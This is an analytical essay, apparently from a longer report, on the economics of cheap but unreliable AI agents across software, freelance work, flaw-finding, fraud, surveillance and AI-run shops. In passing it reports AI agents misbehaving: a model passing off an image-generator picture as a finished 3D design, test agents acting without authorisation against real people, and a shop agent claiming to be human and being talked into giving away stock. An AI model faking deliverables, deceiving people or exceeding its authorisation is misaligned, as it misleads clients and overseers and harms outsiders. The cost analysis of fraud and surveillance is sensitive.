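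The formula assumes that the buyer always notices a failure and throws the work away, so a failure is worth nothing. If the buyer uses the bad work and loses L as a result, the thresholds apply to V + L instead of V. A $50 job that could cause $1,000 of damage should therefore be treated like a $1,050 job and given to the freelancer, even though AI alone would be the better choice for a $50 job without that risk.

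### Experienced developers with and without AI

These formulas don't help a firm that can't tell how long its work takes. A METR study found that developers could be wrong even about whether AI was speeding them up. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, mature software projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

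Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The trial is now dated, since it used models from early 2025, and its setting was hard for AI because the developers knew their code very well and the projects had high standards. But the developers' mistake about time still matters to anyone who relies on staff to report whether AI has made them faster. METR (2026) itself still runs such surveys. It calls them a useful complement to other evidence, but flawed because people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities.

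METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who brought more than 800 tasks. The table shows the results of both trials.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the original group, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

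Both of the later intervals include no change. METR nevertheless thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026 and that its figures understate the speedup, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

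Suppose, hypothetically, that AI cuts the time by 4% on the tasks that developers submit and by 50% on the other 30% of their work, which they hold back. The true saving is then about 18%, more than four times the measured one. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made the problem worse. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some said that the quality of their code, or the amount of tests and documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI.

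METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially and that this kind of trial is no longer reliable. One alternative METR proposed was to give everyone the same task. METR did this when it compared people using Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5, and it found a large gain from the newer model.

### Code that passes the tests

Software is usually checked with automatic tests, which miss a lot. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of well-known open-source projects to review 296 code changes written by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. All the changes in the main analysis had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they didn't know which changes came from AI.

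The maintainers would have accepted about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, after adjusting for how strictly they judged human changes. Some of the rejected changes broke other code or didn't fix the bug, while others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but only about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. Both figures are uncertain because the benchmark has few long tasks, but METR is confident that the tests give a much higher horizon.

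The rejected work was not necessarily useless. Unlike human contributors, the agents had only one attempt and could not respond to comments, and METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems. But rejection means another round of review. A manager who counts changes that pass the tests will overestimate how much work the agents have finished, and maintainers will spend time reading code they then reject.

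### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of whether clients would accept AI work. It uses 240 past projects, selected from 550 that were bought from freelancers on Upwork, with some added from elsewhere. They cover 23 kinds of work, including game development, architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed to do the job and a professional's finished work.

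The projects average about 29 hours and $630, but a few that took more than 100 hours or cost over $10,000 pull those averages up. The medians are 11.5 hours and $200. The averages imply a price to beat of about $22 an hour, far below the $78 loaded hourly cost of an American professional. The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team.

Three people compare each AI result with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. An agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the professional's by this standard. The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easier to reach when nearly every result is a clear failure. They took an average of 11.4 minutes per result, which is long enough to see that a video lasts eight seconds instead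 of eight minutes, but probably too short to find a wrong measurement deep inside a building plan.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, successfully completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Those six earned $1,720, or $287 each, which is less than half the average price of all the projects. The most common fault across all the agents was poor quality, in 45.6% of results. Work was incomplete in 35.7% and files were corrupted in 17.6%, and some results had more than one fault.

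| Date | Best model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The first three figures come from the benchmark's makers and appear on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The last is from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In 13 months the best agent went from failing almost all of the 240 projects to completing about 99 of them, though it still failed most.

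Part of the gain came from spending more on each attempt. For the July results, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on every attempt, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average professional's price. With the same budget and a 41.3% success rate, the cost would be $363. Most runs probably stayed below the cap, so the true costs are lower. But half of the projects cost the client $200 or less, and on those a $150 attempt would lose money even at a 41.3% success rate.

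Success on these projects also stays flat or rises slightly as the projects get longer for people, whereas it falls in METR's software tasks. Current models can't transcribe music or try out a fast-moving game, which a professional does quickly, but they can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours. A buyer therefore can't use the length of a freelance project to predict whether an agent will manage it.

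Failures by the newest models are harder to detect. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had made it with an image generator, and its 3D model was misshapen, which was only apparent on opening the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models. It accepted too much work from newer ones, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, when human judges accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. If human judges have the same problem to a lesser degree, undetected errors could become a larger share of all errors as models improve.

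### Buying reliability with extra instances

Cheap instances can make up for some unreliability by checking one another. In the July tests, a second agent played a demanding client and sent work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this helped, because agents tend to overrate their own work. But a critic that can't operate the 3D software will miss the fake picture, just as the AI judge did.

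Voting works better when the steps are small. If each instance has an independent 90% chance of being right about a step, the majority of three is right 97.2% of the time and the majority of five 99.1%. In the job with 20 stages, the chance of a perfect run rises from 12% with one instance to 57% with three and 84% with five. Using five instances costs five times as much but takes little longer, because they can vote at the same time.

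Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this to an extreme. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked separate instances for each move and accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of any other. If an instance is right with probability p and all wrong answers agree, the chance that the right answer wins is

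p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

A single model instance that gets each move right 99% of the time has essentially no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. If instances vote on each move until one answer leads by three votes, the chance of a perfect game is 34%. A lead of four raises it to 99% and takes only about four votes a move. Very long jobs need only slightly larger leads, because each extra vote in the required lead cuts the error rate about a hundredfold.

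Few professional tasks are like this puzzle, in which a fixed rule determines the right move at every step and a program can check at once whether two answers match. Two drafts of a legal opinion never match, and nobody can cut the opinion into a million pieces that each have one right answer. Voting also depends on the errors being independent and the right answer being the most common one. If every instance has a 40% chance of being right and the wrong answers agree, a vote of five is right 32% of the time, so voting makes the result worse while making it look more certain. On METR's tasks, where a model's runs usually all succeed or all fail, more votes would often confirm the mistake.

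### Consistency, and how often people are wrong

A model that can do something once may not do it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five got 96% to 98% right in one try, but when a model had to answer correctly on every repeat and on slightly changed versions of the question, the average fell to 86%. A model with a 97% chance of success on each of five independent tries would also get all five right 86% of the time. Misread images caused 73% of the mistakes, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text.

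For a firm that gives a model the same simple job every day, the 86% is the more useful number. It is probably too pessimistic for ordinary easy work, because the researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The firm would also need to know how often a person makes mistakes when repeating the same job.

This is why the $1,900 calculation counts only the model's extra errors. If the professional makes five errors per hundred tasks and the model makes ten, the firm pays for five more. If the model makes three, and its errors are no worse than the professional's, the firm saves money on both the work and the errors, so the model is the better choice however much an error costs.

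People also do badly in some of the same tests. On review, METR's maintainers approved only 68% of the human code changes that their projects had already accepted, so an AI model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% does half as well as people on this measure. In the Chinese study of office work, people succeeded on just 21% of the jobs under strict marking, compared with 14% for the best model. In Merali's trial, the average grade of people working without AI was well below the 5 out of 7 that earned a bonus. All three figures partly reflect how strict the graders were, so they are more useful for comparing people with models than for estimating how often either is wrong.

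People's errors also vary more than those of identical model instances. If 20 accountants prepare 400 tax returns, one who misunderstands a new rule gets about 20 of them wrong. If 400 instances of one model misunderstand it, every return that involves the rule is wrong. A reviewer who spots the pattern can correct them together, but if nobody does, the firm makes the same mistake for every affected client.

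## Which routes to power reward cheap, plentiful, middling work?

An agent that fails nine times in ten is no use to a firm that needs one particular contract drafted, but it may be very useful for finding a flaw in a million lines of code, where one success can be worth far more than ten attempts cost.

### Four features that make quantity pay

Buying middling work in bulk makes sense when the task has four features. The work splits into independent pieces, so thousands of instances can work at the same time. A payment, a crash or a passed test is enough to identify success, so nobody has to read every result. Failures do little harm. The payoff is either the sum of many small gains, as in selling cheap goods, or the single best result, as in a search for a new drug.

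The cost of failure matters more than the price of an attempt. If a success is worth V, an attempt costs c and a failure costs a further L, bulk attempts make money when the chance of success is greater than

(c + L) / (V + L)

Suppose a success is worth $500 and an attempt costs $5. If failures cost nothing more, the agent needs to succeed only 1% of the time to break even. If each failure also does $50 of damage, it needs to succeed 10% of the time. Cutting the price of an attempt to $0.50 lowers the break-even rate to 0.1% in the first case, but only to 9.2% in the second.

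When only the best result counts, each extra attempt adds less than the one before. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above. An agent whose average attempt is two standard deviations worse than an expert's can therefore match the expert's average attempt by making about 30 attempts, if someone picks the best. The attempts may cost very little, but they don't help if nobody can tell which is best.

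The table scores the main routes to power on each feature. A 2 means the feature holds for most of the work, a 1 means it holds for some of it, and a 0 means it mostly does not hold. The scores are rough judgements, and for cyber operations and surveillance they apply only to the part of the route named in the table.

| Route | Splits up | Success shows | Failures cheap | Payoff adds up, or best result counts | Total |
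|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations: finding flaws | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Fraud | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Money from many small sales or jobs | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Technology | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Surveillance: reading and sorting text | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Mass persuasion | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Administration | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

A single score of 0 can ruin a route even if its total is decent. Government offices, for instance, handle millions of separate cases, but each wrong decision harms someone. Australia's automated debt-recovery scheme, Robodebt, shows the danger, though it used no language model. It raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 welfare recipients, and the government had to refund or cancel about A$1.7 billion.

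Money loses a point because rivals can buy the same labour. Someone who sells product descriptions written by agents may do well for a few months, but competition then pushes the price towards the cost of an attempt. The technology score averages very different kinds of work. The agents that settled the Navier–Stokes problem could use Lean to reject bad proofs, whereas a team developing a battery has to build each design and charge it hundreds of times.

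### Finding software flaws

Searching for software flaws has all four features. Agents can examine thousands of functions separately, a crash shows that something is wrong, a failed attempt costs only the price of its tokens, and finding one serious flaw can justify the whole search.

In April 2026 Anthropic described a campaign of about 1,000 runs with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected partners. The campaign cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) take "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, which puts the cost per finding at $417 to $833 at most. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

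Other measurements differ widely. *PatchIsland* (2026) reports the cost of the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which automated systems found and repaired flaws in 54 million lines of code. Lu and Chen (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, gave several agents the same ten programs with known flaws and told them where to start looking.

| Search | Spending | Result | Cost per flaw |
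|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview campaign, 2026 | under $20,000 | 24 to 48 findings (assumed) | under $417 to $833 |
| AI Cyber Challenge final, 2025 | $359,000 | 43 flaws and 31 repairs | about $8,300 |
| Ten known flaws, OpenCode harness | $8.58 | crashed 10 of 10 programs | $0.86 |
| Ten known flaws, Cybench harness | $49.34 | crashed 5 of 10 programs | $9.87 |

The contest looks expensive partly because competing teams paid to find the same flaws and the total includes repairs. Lu and Chen's costs are low because the agents were told that each program had a flaw and where to begin. The two harnesses ran the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the more expensive agent cost over five times as much and found half as many flaws.

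Scanning a lot of code for obvious problems costs even less. In *OpenAnt*, Korda and Evron (2026) report that scanning eight large open-source projects cost about $1,461, or $183 each. Their program first discards the code that outside input can't reach, which cut the encryption library OpenSSL from 15,232 functions to 390 before a model read any of them. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) puts the cost of checking one small software package at about nine cents.

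Checking the findings can cost more than producing them. In an earlier project, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports about the Firefox browser, and its maker Mozilla accepted 22 as real vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that an expert would need half an hour to two hours to check each report, at $100 to $250 an hour. That adds $255 to $2,545 to the cost of each accepted flaw. They also point out that a flaw still has to be turned into a usable attack. Several hundred attempts to do this with Firefox flaws cost about $4,000 and produced two crude attacks, which worked only in a test version with security features removed.

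### Who gains from cheaper flaws

Defenders can run the same searches. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, but once the owner repairs a flaw, no attacker can use it. Repairs are also cheap to attempt. In *PatchBench* (2026), 11 agents each tried 213 repairs for a total of about $6,500, or $2.77 an attempt. Raising the spending limit per repair from $5 to as much as $25 soon stopped helping, so quantity helps less in repair than in search.

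The public record suggests that software owners have gained most so far. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) counted 89,749 new entries in the public list of known vulnerabilities from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Entries that companies and projects filed about their own software rose 2.8-fold, while those from outside researchers and bounty programmes rose 1.6-fold. Few entries name the tool that found the flaw, so AI's share of the increase is unknown. But owners always had access to their own code, so something else made searching it much more productive.

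Attacks have not sped up in the same data. Among flaws that attackers exploited within 90 days, the median time from publication to the official record of an attack was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may be keeping up or that attackers may not yet use these tools at scale, but the records can't distinguish between these explanations. Attackers do sometimes use agents. Lbath and colleagues cite a report from the company Gambit Security that describes a campaign against hundreds of online retailers at $25 a target.

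### Fraud and persuasion

In 2008 researchers at the University of California infiltrated a network of hijacked computers that was sending advertisements for a fake pharmacy. Nearly 350 million emails led to 28 sales worth about $2,700 in all, or $8 per million emails. The business could survive only because sending an email cost almost nothing.

Tailoring each message would have cost about 40 times what the pharmacy campaign earned per message. At the mid-2026 price of Google's cheap Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reading 500 tokens about each recipient and writing 100 words would cost about $325 per million messages. Tailored text therefore pays only if it brings far more replies or far more money from each reply.

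The larger sums come from slower frauds. The FBI's complaint centre recorded 859,532 internet crime complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Phishing, in which criminals send fake messages to collect passwords or card details, accounted for 193,407 complaints and about $70 million, or $360 each. Investment fraud accounted for 47,919 complaints but $6.6 billion, or about $137,000 each. These numbers cover only what victims reported and don't show which criminals used AI.

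Investment frauds usually involve weeks of conversation, so labour is a large part of the cost. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in 2012 that the main expense in these frauds is the time spent on people who reply but never pay. As an invented example, suppose each reply takes ten hours of labour at $5 an hour and one in 200 leads to a payment. Each payment then costs the criminals $10,000, so only fairly wealthy victims are worth pursuing. If an AI agent can handle each reply for $1, each payment costs $200, and people with a few hundred dollars in savings become worthwhile targets. Cheap labour would then increase the total amount of fraud and spread it to poorer victims.

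Fraud still isn't a perfect fit for cheap, plentiful, middling work, because failed attempts leave evidence. A victim who becomes suspicious may alert a bank, which can freeze the account meant to receive other victims' money. Criminals also need accounts to move the proceeds through, and AI models don't make those much easier to get.

A conversation meant to persuade a voter costs just as little, but it doesn't end in a payment. If a model reads 5,000 tokens and writes 1,500 in each conversation, a million conversations would cost $25,000 at the November price of GPT-6.2 Sol. Paid canvassers who managed five conversations an hour at $25 an hour would cost $5 million for the same number. But the campaign can't see how anyone votes, so it needs polls or experiments to learn which messages work. It also has to find a million people willing to talk.

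### Reading and sorting text

Surveillance has always needed a lot of staff. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees in a country of some 16 million people. Part of surveillance work is reading, which is now one of the cheapest tasks to automate.

A person reading 240 words a minute would need about 52,000 hours to read a million documents of 750 words each. That is 25 years of full-time work and costs $4.1 million at the loaded rate of $78 an hour. Having a model read each document once and write a 20-token verdict would cost about $8,800 with GPT-6.2 Astra and about $280 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at its mid-2026 price. The person is 460 times as expensive as Astra and 14,500 times as expensive as Flash-Lite.

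The model's mistakes reduce its cost advantage but don't eliminate it. Suppose 100 of the million documents matter, and the model flags 90 of them but also 1% of the rest. Analysts then have to read about 10,000 irrelevant documents along with the 90, which takes 525 hours and costs $41,000, over four times Astra's bill. The two stages together are still about 80 times cheaper than having people read everything.

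How much the errors matter depends on who suffers from them. A law firm searching for evidence loses some time on each irrelevant document and may lose the case because of one of the ten relevant ones it missed. A government looking for dissidents may not care that more than 99% of the people its model flags have done nothing, because those people suffer for the mistake. Such a government can use a much worse model than the law firm can.

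### When effort works as a filter

Many institutions use human effort to decide whom to take seriously, often unintentionally. Anyone who spends two hours on a job application probably wants the job and thinks they might get it. If the applicant values an hour at $25 and the job at $5,000 more than the alternative, applying makes sense only when the chance of success is above 1%. If an agent writes the application for 50 cents, the threshold falls to 0.01%. The employer then receives far more applications, and each one is weaker evidence of interest.

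In online experiments, economists pay people to do tedious tasks, such as adding numbers or decoding letters, and treat the results as a sign of how hard people are willing to work. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave eight of these tasks to 23 AI models, 20 times each. The best two, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 82.5% right, and running either one through the 20 rounds of a task cost less than 25 cents on average. At a typical payment of 25 cents per correct answer, every model would have yielded a profit of $2.66 to $3.92 per task.

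The tasks that were hard for models were not the ones economists regard as demanding. All the models added numbers perfectly, but on average they correctly counted the zeros in a table only 27% of the time. Researchers could switch to counting zeros, but that probably won't work for long, since Gemini 3.1 Pro already counted them correctly 85% of the time. Belotti and colleagues found that a participant who used the best model for each task would get 93% right overall.

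Flooding a public consultation doesn't require a language model. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies submitted 8.5 million of them in support of repeal, and one 19-year-old student submitted 7.7 million against it. Investigators could spot many of the fakes because they repeated the same text. A model can write each comment differently, which removes one of the easiest ways to catch fakes.

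### Flaw reports to open-source projects

Reports of software flaws have become the best-documented case of flooding by AI, and many of the reports are correct. Open-source projects depend on maintainers, often volunteers, who check each report and write the fix. For years, the difficulty of finding flaws limited the number of reports.

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger by 2 November in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), with only 217 (0.6%) marked as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, shows that this comparison is unfair because Anthropic had reported only 5,087 findings to maintainers, in 680 projects. The maintainers had released fixes for 629 of those findings, or 12%. Outside security firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they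 had reviewed only about 6,400.

Maintainers fixed a larger share of reports that had been checked more carefully before they were sent. According to Lbath and colleagues, maintainers had fixed 25% of the reports that a security firm reviewed first and 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly. They put the rate at 58% to 94% for three programmes that sent outside maintainers small numbers of carefully selected reports. Part of the difference may come from the age and severity of the flaws. Still, according to KIberblick, maintainers fixed 80% of the 120 reports from its own small scanner, which checks every finding before reporting it.

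Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, spent hours on five "confirmed" Mythos findings in May and was left with one low-severity flaw. VulnCheck says curl later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, though KIberblick could not check the post behind that figure. Severity ratings add to the work. Contractors who reviewed 198 early findings agreed with the model's rating on 89% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*. But in a later comparison that VulnCheck quotes, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high, compared with 51.3% for maintainers.

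The searches also began to find the same flaws again. Between September and November the ledger's count of duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670, and Anthropic (2026) lowered its total of reported findings after discovering that many described the same flaw. Searches of the same code by the same model are less independent than they look, so each new flaw should cost more to find as the easy ones run out.

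Maintainers have responded by changing how they filter reports. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public posts, because of what it called an "avalanche". Bounty programmes at Google and GitHub now require proof with each report, though nobody has measured the effect. Proof is a better filter than effort because an agent can easily produce proof only when the flaw is real. Employers can't ask job applicants for anything similar, so they may turn to fees, identity checks or interviews, which make it harder for some honest people to apply.

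### Music on Deezer

Music streaming may reward volume less than it appears to. A generator can turn out any number of songs, a song that nobody plays costs almost nothing, and the royalties add up. In October 2026 the French streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). But those tracks brought in only 1% to 3% of streams.

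Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, with uploaders using software to play their own songs and collect royalties. If the same proportion held in 2026, real listening to AI music made up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

Deezer's measures explain part of this. It detects AI tracks, keeps them out of its recommendations and playlists, and pays no royalties on fraudulent streams. In July it also began deleting AI tracks that uploaders had promoted with fake plays or that nobody had played for six months (PCWPlus, *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*). New tracks of any kind also compete with decades of older music, so half of the uploads would never get half of the streams.

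AI music may reach more people on services that filter less. According to *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October already had at least one AI track in their playlists. Yet 74% of the streaming users surveyed thought they had none. The 57% includes people with only one such track, and Deezer has a reason to publicise the figure because it licenses its detection software. Still, the figure suggests that AI music's small share of streams on Deezer reflects the service's filter as well as its listeners' tastes. In a blind test with two AI songs and one by people, 97% of listeners couldn't tell which was which.

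Deezer's listeners had no more time to listen after the 90,000 tracks arrived. When attention is scarce, making more of something mostly lowers the average attention each item gets, and power moves to whoever decides what people see first.

### Large organisations or small groups

This is the best argument that large organisations will gain most from cheap labour. They own the chips or can pay for them, and they own the app stores, search engines and feeds that the output has to pass through. They may also get the best models first. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic let customers see the results of code scans by Claude Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to the model.

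Small groups arguably gain more than large ones because they were short of staff. Adding the equivalent of 100 workers increases a company of 10,000 by 1%, but it makes a group of three 34 times as large. Models with downloadable weights also limit how long anyone can keep an ability exclusive. About four months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview, a Chinese company released GLM 5.3 with downloadable weights. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM 5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%.

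Cheaper labour helps a smaller group more when a route to power requires a fixed amount of labour than when it is a contest. Suppose one side spends $1 billion competing for an audience and the other spends $1 million. If labour becomes ten times cheaper for both, the smaller side still produces about 0.1% of the messages. But if a project needs $10 million of skilled labour at the old price, a group with $1 million can afford it only after the price falls. The larger side could already afford it, so it gains much less.

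Advertising, political persuasion and music are mostly contests between rivals. Fraud against individuals and the search for a single flaw have a minimum cost, so cheap labour should help small groups most there. In the data on software flaws, the largest rise was in flaws that owners reported in their own code, but the number of different people and groups credited with finding flaws also rose, from 3,987 to 10,326, and 70% of the credits went to finders with no earlier record. Those newcomers mostly helped to get flaws fixed. The lower cost also helps people who keep the flaws they find secret, and they don't appear in the public list.

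## Which routes to power need reliable work more than cheap work?

A search for software flaws can succeed after thousands of failed attempts, but in other work one failure ruins the whole result. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it broke apart in 1986 because cold weather stopped its rubber seals, called O-rings, from working. The economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after the O-rings.

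### The O-ring model

In Kremer (1993), *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, a product takes n tasks, and a worker's skill q is the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task on average. A worker with a q of 0.95 might ruin one product in twenty or take 5% off the value of every one. Leaving out equipment, expected output is

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB

where B is what each worker would produce if nobody made mistakes. Because the skills multiply, a job with 20 steps yields 36% of its full value if each step is 95% reliable and 82% if each is 99% reliable. A firm can run as many of these chains as it likes, but Kremer assumes that within a chain it can't replace one good chef or copywriter with two mediocre ones.

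A weak worker therefore does the most damage on a strong team. Suppose a 20-step job is worth $1 million only if every step is done correctly, and 20 people each do one step correctly 99% of the time. Replacing one of them with an agent that is right 95% of the time lowers the job's expected value by $33,000, far more than the firm is likely to save on one step's wages. If the other 19 people were right only 80% of the time, the same replacement would lower it by less than $600. Kremer concludes that firms will employ people of similar skill together. By the same logic, the most careful organisations would lose the most by using cheap but mediocre work.

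Agents differ from Kremer's workers because running them again costs so little. Extra instances help only if somebody or something notices the failed step and the agent can repeat it. Suppose an agent retries each step until it succeeds, but a share f of failures ends the whole job, perhaps because an opponent notices. With a success rate of p per try, the agent gets through a step with probability

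p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

The table gives the chance of completing 20 steps.

| Success rate per try | Every failure is fatal | One failure in 5 is fatal | One failure in 20 is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 38% | 78% |
| 95% | 36% | 81% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 96% | 99% |

An agent that is right 95% of the time and can recover from four in five of its failures does about as well as one that is right 99% of the time but cannot recover. On some tasks, having several instances vote before acting can raise the first-try success rate.

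### What nobody can retry

Secret operations come closest to the left-hand column of the table. In June 1972 a guard at the Watergate building in Washington found tape holding a door unlocked and removed it. The burglars taped the door again, the guard called the police, and two years later President Nixon resigned. Exposure can't be undone, and the longer an operation runs, the more likely it is to be exposed. At a 0.1% chance of exposure per day, an operation has a 69% chance of staying secret for one year and a 16% chance for five years. At 1% per day, it has less than a 3% chance of staying secret for one year.

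Adding agents can raise that daily risk of exposure, because any of them might make a mistake that reveals the operation. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted without authorisation against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team had noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems. But agents can also replace staff who might talk to a journalist, so an operation with few people and many agents may leak less than one with many people. Such an operation still has to wait for suppliers, building work and laboratory tests, and each month of waiting adds to the risk.

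Nobody can take back an offer or an admission in a negotiation, so a seller who reveals the lowest price they would accept permanently loses an advantage. Companies may also have to honour what their software promises. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about fares for bereaved travellers. Thousands of AI instances can prepare for a negotiation by rehearsing arguments and checking drafts, but the talks can move only as fast as the other side's board, cabinet or parliament makes decisions.

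An opponent can also manipulate an agent by trying many arguments. If the agent resists 99% of manipulative arguments, someone who tries 100 different ones has a 63% chance of finding one that works.

Military commanders can't repeat a surprise attack or undo an order that killed the wrong people. They can test plans in simulation as often as they like, and cheap AI instances are useful for that. But carrying out a plan depends on how fast troops, fuel and ammunition move, which extra planners can do little to change.

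Running a large organisation leaves more room for error. Most of its work recurs, so a manager can correct this month's bad stock order next month, and audits can catch mistakes. Fewer mistakes are irreversible, but they include bad mergers, false accounts and fatal safety failures. Much of the remaining work has to wait for outsiders. A drug company can't finish a trial before its patients have had time to recover or relapse, and a firm in a dispute has to wait for the court.

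Winning trust takes longest, because a record of kept promises grows only as the promises fall due. A lender that wants to see ten years of repayments has to wait ten years, and a candidate who loses a US House election has to wait two years for the next regular one. Extra labour cannot shorten either wait. One discovered lie can destroy the record, and a lie by one AI instance does wider damage because it is evidence about every other copy of the same model.

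### Shops run by AI

Running a small shop is a lower-stakes test of long unsupervised work, because most mistakes cost a few dollars. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, let a version of Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. Anthropic reports that the shop lost money, that the agent at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

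For the second phase, Anthropic upgraded the model and gave the shopkeeper an AI boss called Seymour Cash. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways halved and the shop became profitable, although the boss had mixed results. A similar vending machine later went bankrupt after reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* manipulated its agent into giving away the entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

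In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real boutique in San Francisco, Andon Market, run by an agent called Luna with $100,000 to spend and a three-year lease. In August Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written a policy on lateness and then forgotten it. People at Andon Labs reviewed the dismissal and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), which also describes the trouble agents have acting without a direct prompt. By September the shop was losing money fast and a visiting reporter found no customers, according to Slashdot.

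A café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm also did badly. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of the first week, when the AI agent ordered 120 eggs even though the café had no stove. The agent also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches to stop fresh ones from spoiling. Under Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the café lost about $6,000 in two months, before fixed costs. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told the AI Engineer (2026) conference that results improved modestly after a GPT model took over.

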